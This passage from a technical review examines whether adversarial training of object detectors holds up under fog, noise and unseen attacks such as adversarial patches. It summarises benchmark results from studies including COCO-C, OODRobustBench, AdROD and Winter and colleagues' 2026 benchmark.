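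The same figures can be used to estimate how many false detections an attacker would have to attempt before the defence was worthwhile on security grounds alone. Suppose a missed fire image is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Over 1,000 images, one of them with a fire, raising YOLOv8n's threshold to 0.5 adds an average of 0.13 misses, equivalent to 130 false alarms, and prevents 17 ordinary false alarms. To make up the difference, the attacker would have to cause at least 113 more false alarms with scores between 0.25 and 0.5. Phantoms that score higher don't count because the new threshold doesn't stop them, and many would score higher if the confidences in *APRICOT* are typical. Every hiding attack that the new threshold helped would raise the number further.

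A system that watches video can tolerate a higher threshold if it gets many chances to detect the same object. When scores flicker at random, missing a pedestrian in one frame matters little, because the next frame, a thirtieth of a second later, gives an independent chance of finding them. But fog or an adversarial patch on a coat lowers the score in every frame, so a pedestrian whose score stays at 0.57 will be missed at a threshold of 0.7 for as long as the fog lasts.

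## Whether adversarial training weakens detectors in unseen weather, image quality and scenes

Raising the detection threshold doesn't change the score a detector gives a pedestrian in fog, but adversarial training could raise or lower it. Adversarial training trains a network to rely less on fine texture, which blur and noise destroy, so scores might fall less in blurred or noisy images. But it also trains the network to ignore faint differences between pixels, and in fog these may be all that distinguishes a pedestrian from the background.

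Few researchers have tested whether adversarial training weakens detectors in conditions absent from training. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for making detectors work in such conditions. For adversarial training, it cites two detector papers, Zhang and Wang (2019) and the 2021 paper that introduced Det-AdvProp. Zhang and Wang studied attacks, so only the Det-AdvProp paper bears on this question. Recent benchmarks don't answer it. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) runs detectors on both corrupted and attacked images, but groups its results by backbone and architecture rather than by how the detectors were trained. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) also uses corrupted images, but studies detectors that adapt during use.

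Det-AdvProp and the older method MTD both raised EfficientDet-D3's mAP on corrupted COCO images, using adversarial perturbations of only about 1/255 of the pixel range. Det-AdvProp also helped slightly on photographs from another dataset, VOC.

The remaining evidence is less direct. The detectors that Xu and colleagues tested on corrupted images had all been trained on milder forms of the same corruptions. PBCAT improved Faster R-CNN's detection of unattacked rendered people, who presumably looked different from the people in its training photographs. ARMOR, which isn't strictly adversarial training, did worse than ordinary training under motion blur. None of these experiments tested a detector trained at 4/255 or 8/255 in real fog, rain or darkness.

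### How the corruption benchmark works

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test. It uses digitally corrupted test images from VOC, COCO and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, so the existing hand-drawn boxes still serve as the correct answers. The COCO version, COCO-C, was used to test Det-AdvProp. It has 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital faults), each at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. Developers may not train on these corruptions, but they can use four others, including spatter and Gaussian blur, for checks during development.

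If P(c, s) is the detector's score under corruption c at severity s, the benchmark reports

mPC = average of P(c, s) over all 15 corruptions and 5 severities

rPC = mPC / clean score

Detectors are ranked by their mean performance under corruption (mPC). Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is mPC as a percentage of the score on clean images. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone kept 60% of its clean score on VOC (80.5 fell to 48.6), 50% on COCO (36.3 to 18.2) and 33% on Cityscapes (36.4 to 12.2), where many objects are small.

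Michaelis and colleagues also tested detectors on real driving images from BDD, because simulated snow differs from real snow. A detector trained in clear weather scored 27.8 on clear images, 27.6 on rainy ones and 23.6 on snowy ones. Many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads, so the rain score is weak evidence that the detector copes with falling rain. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. On a version of Cityscapes with realistic simulated fog, the score fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as the fog thickened.

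They conclude that performance on the artificial corruptions predicts performance in natural conditions, because one change to the training data improved both. This is encouraging, but a method could still do well on the 15-corruption average, which includes noise and compression, and do badly at night.

### Separating lower accuracy from greater fragility

They repainted each training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces its texture but keeps its shapes. This differs from adversarial training but also discourages reliance on texture, and it shows how easily robustness tests can mislead. The table gives scores for Faster R-CNN, with the share of the clean score in brackets.

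| Training images | COCO, clean | COCO, corrupted | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, thickest fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 (50%) | 36.4 | 18.7 (51%) |
| Repainted | 21.5 | 14.1 (66%) | 28.5 | 22.5 (79%) |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 (59%) | 36.3 | 26.2 (72%) |

A detector trained only on repainted images kept the largest share of its clean-image score on corrupted COCO images, but still had the lowest score on them because it started much lower. In thick fog on Cityscapes, the same training did better on both measures, despite starting eight points behind the ordinary detector. In the thinnest fog, it still scored lower than the ordinary detector, at 26.2 against 30.2.

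Neither the score nor the share is enough to show whether a training method has made a detector fragile. A fairer comparison is with ordinary detectors that have the same clean accuracy. The difference is called effective robustness:

effective robustness = score under shift − score expected of an ordinary detector with the same clean score

The expected score for COCO can be estimated from tests by Michaelis and colleagues of four versions of Faster R-CNN with increasingly powerful backbones. Their clean scores ran from 36.3 to 41.3, and corrupting the images lowered each score by about 18 points. An ordinary detector with a clean score of 34.6 should therefore get about 16.7 on corrupted images. The detector trained on both kinds of image got 20.4, which gives it an effective robustness of 3.7 points. For a clean score of 21.5, the same subtraction would give an expected score of less than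 4, but 21.5 is too far outside the range of the four detectors for that estimate to be trusted.

The same calculation applies to light adversarial training with MTD at 1/255. Among the six ordinary EfficientDets, each extra point of clean mAP goes with about 0.6 points on corrupted images. The MTD detector lost 1.5 points of clean mAP, so this trend predicts a loss of 0.9 points on corrupted images. It gained 1.1 points instead, so its effective robustness is about 2 points.

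Heavier training probably doesn't have the same result. Li, Chen and Hu's adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, which has a robust backbone, scored 29.9 on clean COCO images, compared with 40.5 for the undefended detector. If corruption lowered the undefended detector's score by between 18 points and half, it would score 20 to 22.5 on corrupted images. The robust detector would have to keep 68% to 75% of its clean score to match that, and no COCO detector in the tables from Michaelis and colleagues kept more than 66%. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that a detector trained at the usual budgets would miss more objects in bad conditions than an undefended one, even if the conditions affected it less.

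### Why noise and fog have opposite effects on classifiers

Researchers have studied image classifiers much more closely than detectors. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly, averaged over five severity levels, for eight of the 15 corruptions tested. The share of clean accuracy kept is in brackets.

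| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 (59%) | 80.2 (92%) |
| Shot noise | 67.7 (70%) | 82.8 (95%) |
| Pixelation | 73.2 (76%) | 85.3 (98%) |
| Motion blur | 80.8 (84%) | 80.5 (92%) |
| Snow | 85.1 (88%) | 82.6 (95%) |
| Contrast | 82.3 (85%) | 77.0 (88%) |
| Brightness | 94.9 (99%) | 87.1 (100%) |
| Fog | 90.0 (93%) | 72.6 (83%) |

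Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight of the 15 corruptions and lowered it on seven. On six of those seven, it lowered accuracy by less than the nine points lost on clean images. Fog was the only corruption that reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy more than the ordinary network's, whether the drop from clean images is measured in points or as a share of clean accuracy.

Summary figures don't show this pattern, and they can disagree. Average accuracy under corruption rose from 77.3% to 81.0%, but mean corruption error, the benchmark's usual summary, worsened from 100 to 108. Mean corruption error divides the network's error under each corruption by the ordinary network's error, then averages the ratios. In fog the error rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7, and a few such ratios outweigh the improvements elsewhere.

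Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, in which low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies form fine detail. Photographs are strongest at low frequencies. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first, and many kinds of blur remove or change that detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the broad areas. The changes that attacks make to fool an ordinary network have more high-frequency content than photographs do, so a network trained on attacked images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on broad areas. This makes it better at handling noise but worse at handling fog.

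They tested this by adding a single wave to each image, one frequency at a time. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest. When they added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. They also trained a network without any attacks, behind a filter that removes fine detail, and found a similar pattern. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% under glass blur but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog.

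Yin and colleagues found that training on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog cut accuracy in the thickest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. This training should have helped if frequency were all that mattered, so their frequency explanation is incomplete. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much, but not low ones, because photographs hold most of their content in the low frequencies.

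Loss of contrast may also contribute. Fog lets through a fraction e^(−βd) of the light from an object at distance d, where β measures the thickness of the fog, and replaces the rest with uniform grey. With β = 0.01 per metre, a pedestrian 100 metres away keeps 37% of their contrast. An outline that differs from the background by 20/255 in clear air then differs by about 7/255, which is smaller than the changes a network learns to ignore when trained at 8/255. But reduced contrast on its own didn't do similar harm on average, as the table shows, which suggests that it isn't the main cause. Yin and colleagues also quote an earlier comparison in which adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe contrast change, so the effect may appear only when little contrast is left.

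These results may not carry over to street scenes. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Image size matters too, because what counts as fine detail in CIFAR10 would, at the same fraction of image width, span a whole distant car in a street photograph. The finest wave that a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR10 image can hold is two pixels long, a sixteenth of the image's width. A sixteenth of a 640-pixel-wide street photograph is 40 pixels, which is wider than a car 80 metres away.

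Even in these tests, AutoAugment, the automatically chosen mix of image transformations, was a better option than adversarial training for someone who cares only about weather and image quality. It reached 86.1% on average under corruption, 94.6% in fog and 96.9% on clean images. It gives no comparable protection against attacks, but its results show that training can improve robustness to noise without harming accuracy in fog.

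### Robust classifiers under shift

Yin and colleagues tested a single adversarially trained network. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust classifiers on the same kinds of corruption and on other photo collections, such as pictures of the same classes from another source. It measured accuracy on these shifted images with and without an attack. The table gives results for five CIFAR10 networks, averaged over the shifts.

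| Training | Clean | Shifted | Attacked | Shifted and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| Most robust network under attack | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| Adversarial training on colour changes | 93.4 | 78.0 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| PLAT | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

For most shifts, accuracy on shifted images rose almost linearly with clean accuracy. A robust network that is more accurate on familiar images is therefore usually more accurate on unfamiliar ones too, which fits the view that adversarial training does much of its harm by lowering clean accuracy. The relationship was weaker for fog, contrast and noise, the corruptions that adversarial training affects most unevenly.

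PLAT and CARD-Deck, two leading methods for coping with corruptions, had the best accuracy on shifted images but almost no resistance to attack. PLAT comes from a study of adversarial training against common corruptions, so the training settings that help in bad weather may be quite different from those that help against attacks. The networks in the table also differ in size and design, so training alone does not explain the gaps between rows.

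Robustness to attack fell sharply on shifted images. On CIFAR10, accuracy under attack was 18 points lower on average across the shifts, 30 points lower in fog and 32 points lower with altered contrast. On ImageNet, raising robustness on familiar images by 10 points raised it in fog by only about one point. Li, Wang and colleagues extended their trend lines to a network with perfect robustness on familiar ImageNet photographs, and predicted that its robustness would be only 43% under shift. That long extrapolation is uncertain, but the fog result comes from measured networks. If detectors behave the same way, protection measured on clear images will be much weaker on a foggy road.

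They also measured effective robustness, but against a line fitted to other robust classifiers, so the results compare kinds of adversarial training with each other, not with ordinary training. By this measure, larger networks and extra training data both helped, and synthetic images helped about as much as real ones on shifted datasets. Most of the advanced augmentation methods raised robustness under shift, but by less than their gains on familiar images would predict.

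In *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors*, Kotyan and Vargas (2023) argue for a different kind of adversarial training, in which the network learns to produce similar internal features for a clean image and its attacked version. They expect this to suppress the effects of natural distortions as well. They point out that training images can't cover every kind of weather, and that networks trained on some distortions often fail on others. The closest test in *OODRobustBench* gives little support for their approach. A classifier that combined adversarial training with a similar contrastive objective scored 64.2% on shifted images, compared with 64.6% for plain adversarial training.

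### Whether a classifier's robustness survives in a detector

Most detectors begin with a backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so a classifier's robustness might carry over to the detector. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested this with Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN, on COCO images with the 15 corruptions. They began with backbones trained on distorted images rather than adversarially attacked ones, and froze them while training the rest of the detector. The table gives the percentage of its clean score that each detector lost.

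| Backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital faults | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36 | 44 | 21 | 18 |
| ResNet-50 trained with ANT | 22 | 39 | 18 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix | 16 | 29 | 15 | 11 |
| Ordinary Swin Transformer | 18 | 38 | 18 | 10 |

Robustness carried over to the detector, but least reliably for weather, where ANT reduced the loss by less than two points. The Swin Transformer, a newer design with no special training, lost the least in bad weather. When Yamada and Otani trained the whole network, as developers usually do, the specially trained backbones kept some of their advantage over the ordinary ResNet, but the Swin Transformer did best overall, so changing the architecture can matter more than changing the training.

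They then took four ResNet-50 backbones that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, with limits of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5 on the total change to an image. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a limit of 5 is about 3.3/255 per colour value, and 0.1 is less than 0.1/255, so the backbone trained with the smallest limit was almost an ordinary network. They trained whole detectors from these backbones on clean COCO images.

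The networks with larger budgets did worse on clean images, both as classifiers and as detectors. Under corruption, they lost a larger share of their accuracy as classifiers but a smaller share as detectors. The network with a budget of 0.1 was the least fragile classifier and the most fragile detector. This reversal shows that a classifier's results under corruption can't predict a detector's. Yamada and Otani also conclude that adversarial training of the backbone doesn't help robustness transfer, but the two trends don't justify a conclusion that strong. A smaller loss under corruption is what supporters of adversarial training would hope for, and because clean accuracy also fell, the scores on corrupted images could have been either higher or lower.

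Detector training in this experiment included no attacked images, so it could have erased some of what the backbones had learned. In a separate test with a backbone trained on augmented images, a lower learning rate reduced the relative loss under corruption but also reduced accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. A low learning rate worked better for Li, Chen and Hu, but they continued adversarial training on the detection dataset.

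Hofmeijer and colleagues give reasons for expecting such differences between classifiers and detectors. A detector has to place a box as well as name a class, and a change of conditions can affect the two abilities differently. Objects fill only a small part of most images, so a method that makes the features of whole images more alike may act mainly on the background. They class adversarial training as "diversification", meaning that it widens the range of images seen in training, and warn that a wider range doesn't guarantee that it includes the conditions a detector will meet. (Their review also covers "adversarial alignment", which despite its name involves no attacked images. It trains a network so that a second network can't tell which dataset an image came from.)

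### What the effect depends on, and how to find out

On present evidence, the effect of adversarial training depends most on the type of shift. It helps with noise and many kinds of blur but hurts in fog, at least for small-image classifiers, and Det-AdvProp's largest gains on corrupted COCO images were also for noise. The perturbation budget probably matters too. Light training at 1/255 helped a detector on corrupted images, but at larger budgets the loss of clean accuracy is likely to outweigh any reduction in fragility. The evidence is weakest on the amount of training data. Extra images made classifiers more robust to shift, but none of these detector studies varied training set size and then tested on shifted images.

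One experiment could separate the three. A team would train the same detector on clear daytime driving images at perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, running each budget once with a tenth of the images and once with all of them. It would also train ordinary detectors with smaller backbones or shorter schedules, so that their clean scores covered the same range as those of the adversarially trained ones. The ordinary detectors would provide the expected scores for measuring effective robustness. The test images would include real fog, heavy rain, snow and night, with synthetic noise and blur for comparison. A second round could use *OOD-CV* (2021), a set of real photographs with a detection task that separates changes in weather, surroundings, texture and shape.

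As well as mAP, the team should report recall and false alarms at a threshold chosen on clear images, because fog could lower all the confidence scores without changing their order, and mAP would not show this. It should also report results for small objects separately, since adversarial training reduces accuracy most on these in clean images.

If the adversarially trained detectors did worse in fog than ordinary ones of equal clean accuracy at every perturbation budget, the sceptics would be right that the training itself makes detectors fragile there. If they did worse only at 4/255 and above, developers could avoid the problem by training with smaller perturbations and accepting less protection. If the gap shrank when the team used all the images, that would point to a shortage of data. If the adversarially trained detectors matched or beat the ordinary ones everywhere, the only drawback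 of adversarial training in new conditions would be the accuracy it had already lost on clean images.

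## Whether adversarial training holds against attacks it did not include

Developers choose the attacks for adversarial training before they deploy a detector, so attackers can later use ones that the training did not include. The min-max objective does not limit the loss for changes outside its perturbation budget, such as a patch larger than any used in training.

### How an attack can differ from the training

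Suppose a developer trains a detector on pictures of stop signs, each with a square patch in the middle that hides the sign. An attack program improves each patch over 30 steps. The table lists ways a later test could differ from this training.

| What changes | Example | Why the training may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Object class | The patch is on a car | The network may have learned to recognise partly covered octagons, not to ignore patches |
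| Size, shape or place | A long patch at the bottom of the sign | It covers features that stayed visible in training |
| Type of change | A faint overlay on the whole sign | It leaves no untouched part of the sign to rely on |
| Optimisation strength | 300 steps instead of 30 | A longer search finds patterns that the training never reached |
| Goal | A patch on a wall that the detector reports as a sign | The training patches never pushed background scores up |
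| Architecture | The same training on another detector | The other detector may have different weaknesses |

Many tests reuse patches made for the undefended detector. If these patches fool the adversarially trained detector, that is convincing evidence against the defence, since an attacker who adapts to it should do at least as well. Resisting them is only weak evidence that the defence works, because patches made for the trained detector might still succeed.

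### Patches on a different object

The clearest evidence on object class comes from *AdROD*, which trained one version of a small YOLO detector on stop signs with patches and another on people with patches. Each version's mAP on clean COCO images fell from 56.2 to 53.9 at an IoU of 0.5. An attack counted as successful if the detector produced no box on the object, gave it the wrong class or placed the box badly. The table gives success rates for digitally added patches at a threshold of 0.3.

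| Object and patch | Undefended | Trained on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, four kinds | 37.5–85.1% | 9.3–19.0% | 15.3–21.8% |
| Person, rectangular | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person, square | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light, small | 44.3% | 23.4% | 9.6% |
| Traffic light, wide | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |
| Car, free position | 86.8% | 50.4% | 28.8% |

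Adversarial training on stop signs protected well against attacks on stop signs but did not protect against attacks on people, and the square patch became slightly more successful. Attacks on cars still succeeded more than half the time, but the training stopped at least a third of the attacks that had worked on cars and traffic lights, so some of what the network learned carried over. It is unclear why the training helped with cars but not with people.

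The person-trained version was tested on a printed patch on a real stop sign, filmed from an approaching vehicle. It did much worse than the version trained on stop signs. Both had trained on patches, so the difference in object class was enough to remove much of the protection. The team then covered stop signs with semi-transparent patterns. This type of attack was new to both versions, but the object class was also new to the person-trained version, which again did noticeably worse. At opacities above 30%, the pattern hid so much of the sign that every detector performed poorly.

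AdROD itself trains only on clean images. For each frame it generates ten slightly different detectors from random numbers, and each receives the image with its pixels shuffled differently. Hiding an object from all ten is harder than hiding it from one. Its clean mAP was 54.1, about the same as the adversarially trained versions, but running it continuously takes 13 times as much computation as the undefended detector. It addresses only hiding attacks.

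The team made all the patches in the table to attack the undefended detector. They ran adaptive attacks only on AdROD, where the best one raised the success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to 25.7%. The stop-sign version had no adaptive test, so it might do worse on its own class than the table suggests. AdROD's adaptive test may also have been too easy, because the search had probably not found good patches. Patches optimised against ten sampled detectors fooled even the undefended detector on only 22% to 33% of images, compared with 73% for the ordinary patch.

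### Longer searches and misplaced patches

The number of steps in an attack limits how far it can move from its starting pattern. Suppose every pixel of a patch starts at a brightness of 0.5 and each step can change it by 0.01. After 30 steps, the pixels lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so training on 30-step patches never includes the strongest contrasts. After 50 steps, a pixel can have any brightness, and further steps let the attacker find better combinations.

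Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) ran an early test of this in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*. They applied plain adversarial training to a YOLOv3 detector, using Inria photographs of people with a patch on each person meant to hide them from the detector. They then attacked the trained detector directly. The table gives mAP for versions trained on attacks of 30, 50 and 80 steps. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

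| Test attack | Undefended | Trained at 30 | Trained at 50 | Trained at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 88.9 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| 10 steps | 6.0 | 90.1 | – | – |
| 50 steps | 0.0 | 67.8 | 97.4 | 97.6 |
| 100 steps | 0.0 | 48.6 | 73.7 | 97.6 |
| 200 steps | – | – | 65.0 | 67.2 |
| 300 steps | – | – | 56.8 | 68.3 |

Training on stronger attacks raised the attack strength needed to weaken the defence. A 100-step attack halved the score of the version trained on 30-step attacks but did not affect the version trained on 80-step attacks. With a 200-step attack, the 80-step version lost 30 points but still scored far above the undefended detector.

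Some of these scores are suspiciously high. The version trained at 50 steps scored 97.4 under attack but only 82.3 on clean images. The version trained at 30 steps scored 95.4 when the patches contained random noise, and Chiang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat a patch as a sign of a person. Such a detector might report a person where there is only a patch on a wall, and a test of hiding attacks would not reveal this error.

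On COCO, Chiang and colleagues put one patch at a random position in each image and trained the detector against a 10-step attack. Clean mAP fell only from 52.3 to 51.6. When they tripled the number of steps in the test attack, the trained detector's score fell from 45.4 to 41.9, while the undefended detector's fell from 34.7 to 26.1. This decline was much smaller than on Inria, perhaps because the detector could not use the patch as a clue, or because a randomly placed patch leaves most objects uncovered.

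Adversarial Pixel Masking proposes a defence of the same name, which puts a second network in front of the detector. This network multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1, and adversarial training trains it to black out patches. The attacker knew the weights of both networks. With YOLOv3 on Inria, clean mAP was 87.8, and mAP under attack fell only from 90.1 at 10 attack steps to 88.3 at 100.

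The same defence did much worse on another detector, RetinaNet. Chiang and colleagues found that clean mAP fell from 71.1 to 66.4, and the score under attack fell from 63.0 at 10 steps to 19.7 at 100. They attribute this to RetinaNet's lower accuracy on clean images. If the detector makes many mistakes even after the patch is gone, the masking network gets little reward for removing it and tends to let the whole image through.

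Moving or resizing the patch also weakened the defence on YOLOv3. In training, each patch was square, 0.8 times as wide as the person and in the middle of the body. At 50 attack steps, the score was 88.6 with patches like these, 81.7 with patches at the bottom of the person and 84.7 with patches 0.5 times the person's width. With both changes it fell to 62.3, a drop of 26.3 points, while the separate drops add up to only 10.8. This may be a quirk of one test, since the score was 83.7 with a patch 0.6 times the person's width in the same low position, but it is still a reason to test changes in combination.

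### Patches made for the trained detector

Some of the evidence that adversarial training protects against unseen patches comes from *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2021), which trains detectors against fabrication patches. A generator network produces a patch for any of COCO's 80 classes. Training alternates between improving the generator's patches and teaching the detector to ignore them, so the attacks change as the detector learns.

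The team then tested the detectors with patches that the generator had not made. One kind came from optimising the pixels directly, as Braunegg and colleagues did for APRICOT. The other came from a method that favours natural-looking patterns. Each cell of the table gives the original detector's mAP, then the trained detector's. The original detector's score always comes from patches made for it.

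| Test | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.8, 41.4 | 40.6, 40.8 | 45.7, 45.5 |
| Pixel patches made for the original | 3.9, 33.1 | 3.5, 30.9 | 4.4, 40.6 |
| Pixel patches made for the trained detector | 3.9, 5.6 | 3.5, 4.4 | 4.4, 14.9 |
| Natural-looking patches made for the original | 4.8, 9.7 | 3.8, 15.0 | 7.7, 20.4 |
| Natural-looking patches made for the trained detector | 4.8, 5.1 | 3.8, 4.9 | 7.7, 17.6 |

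Adversarial training hardly changed clean accuracy and protected very well against old pixel patches. These did little more harm to the trained Faster R-CNN than a patch of random noise, which only covers part of the image and under which the detector scored 36.4. But new patches made for the trained detectors removed nearly all of the gain for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Mask R-CNN, which had a larger backbone here, kept more of it. Natural-looking patches did considerable damage even when they were made for the original detector, probably because they looked unlike anything the generator produced.

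Gittings and colleagues suggest that the generator did not produce enough different attacks. *IPG* tries to solve this by making more varied hiding patches. A conventional attack optimises one patch on all the available images. IPG draws a random subset of about 550 images, improves a patch on them, saves the result and continues with a new subset. In one test, this produced 25 patches in 113 hours, while a single conventional patch took 49 hours. The IPG patches were slightly weaker, with an average attack success of 60.0% compared with 66.9%.

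The team trained a YOLOv5 detector on equal numbers of clean and patched images, using 50 IPG patches. Its clean mAP, averaged over ten IoU levels, was 46.8, compared with 47.0 for the original detector. The next table gives the percentage of objects each detector missed, which is how the team defines attack success.

| Patch on the images | Original detector | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52.5 | 17.8 |
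| IPG patches used in training | 62.1 | 16.2 |
| New IPG patches made for the trained detector | – | 58.8 |

The training made the 50 patches it included almost ineffective, but new patches made in the same way were nearly as successful as the old ones had been on the original detector. The mAP scores were also close, at 26.3 for the original detector with patches and 30.0 for the trained detector with new ones. The team still concludes that the training significantly improves the detector's inherent robustness, which is hard to justify from a reduction of 3.3 points in attack success.

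The trained detector missed 39% of objects in clean images but only 18% in images with noise patches. This may be because the two tests used different images or thresholds, or because this detector too learned to treat a patch as a sign of an object. The study doesn't include a detector trained on 50 conventional patches, so it can't show how much the extra variety helped.

### Mixing attacks with different goals

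Winter and colleagues used a wider range of attacks in their February 2026 benchmark. They measured errors in finding objects separately from errors in naming them. For the first, they merge all classes into one and calculate average precision as usual. This measure, APloc, ignores wrong labels. The second is the classification success ratio (CSR):

CSR = objects with a well-placed box of the right class / all real objects

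If several well-placed boxes surround an object, the one with the highest score determines the object's label. In an image set with 100 objects, an attack that mislabels 40 of them lowers CSR by up to 40 points and leaves APloc almost unchanged. An attack that only adds false boxes lowers APloc but not CSR. Hiding 40 objects lowers both, so CSR isn't fully independent of localisation, as Winter and colleagues describe it.

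The benchmark covers attacks that alter the whole image and excludes patches. It has no attack designed purely to hide objects, because the team found no recent one with available code. Of the attacks it includes, CAA and EBAD change labels, OSFD disrupts both boxes and labels by distorting the network's internal features, and Phantom Sponges makes the detector report objects that aren't there.

The team first trained YOLOv3 on COCO, then continued training on VOC images altered by one or more of these attacks. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5. EBAD has a budget of 50/255 unless stated otherwise, and the OSFD test images are the ones made with YOLOv3.

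| Images in the further training | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD at 10/255 | 75.4 | 38.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% CAA | 72.2 | 67.6 | 59.5 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
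| 75% OSFD, 25% CAA | 73.1 | 67.5 | 58.4 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| 33% OSFD, 33% CAA, 34% clean | 71.7 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| 25% OSFD, 75% EBAD | 70.8 | 69.5 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 65.7 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% EBAD | 71.9 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on weak attacks gave little protection against strong ones. The detector trained on EBAD at 10/255 lost almost no clean accuracy, but scored only 39.3 against the same attack at 50/255. The best overall result came from training on a mix of three parts OSFD to one part strong EBAD. That detector did almost as well against each attack as one trained on that attack alone, and it lost 2.8 points on clean images.

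The separate measures help to explain why these two attacks worked well together.

| Training images | EBAD, APloc | EBAD, CSR | OSFD, APloc | OSFD, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 62.9 | 46.2 | 5.2 | 22.3 |
| EBAD | 72.8 | 73.9 | 57.5 | 66.4 |
| OSFD | 66.6 | 62.7 | 73.8 | 78.1 |
| Half of each | 72.5 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

When the detector is trained only on clean images, EBAD mainly causes wrong labels, while OSFD almost destroys localisation. Training against only one of these attacks leaves the detector vulnerable to the other, and training on a mixture of the two fixes both weaknesses. Winter and colleagues conclude that the network has to learn features that withstand both kinds of error.

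Attack strength may matter as much as the difference in goals. EBAD, which attacks labels, visibly distorts the image at 50/255. Training on a mixture of OSFD and this strong EBAD gave better protection against CAA than training on the same proportions of OSFD and CAA, with scores of 69.6 and 67.5. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because no mixture combined OSFD with EBAD at a lower budget.

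Winter and colleagues recommend using only attacked images, because adding clean ones recovered little accuracy on YOLOv3. This advice is less convincing for Faster R-CNN, which scored 74.5 on clean images and 67.4 under OSFD when trained on OSFD alone, but 77.8 and 58.0 when clean images replaced three quarters of the attacked ones. The best mixture for YOLOv3 also lowered Faster R-CNN's clean score more than YOLOv3's, from 80.4 to 74.3.

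### Attacks borrowed from another architecture

Attacks in the benchmark transferred poorly to some transformer detectors but not to others. OSFD images cut the mAP of DINO, a recent transformer detector, by 27% when made with YOLOv3 and by 15% when made with Faster R-CNN. The same images cut the mAP of DETR, an older transformer detector, by about 90%. Images made with a version of Mask R-CNN that has a transformer backbone cut DINO's mAP by 40%. DINO may therefore resist the other attacks partly because it bears little resemblance to the models used to make them.

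No one attacked DINO directly in this benchmark, so its scores don't show how it would perform against an attacker who had its weights. It might be vulnerable to such an attack, since AFOG, an attack designed for transformers, reduced DETR's mAP from 80.3 to 13.2, although resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions brought it back to 66.6.

Patches can transfer even less well. Chiang and colleagues applied patches made for RetinaNet to an undefended YOLOv3, which scored between 81.6 and 83.5, compared with 87.4 on clean images. Patches made for YOLOv3 itself reduced its score to zero. A developer who tested only with patches made for other detectors could conclude that the undefended detector was nearly safe.

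### Whether a wider mixture solves the problem

Training on a mixture changes the objective. With K attacks, where wₖ is the share of images altered by attack k and δₖ is the change it makes, training looks for

min over θ of the sum over k of wₖ · E[L(x + δₖ, θ, y)]

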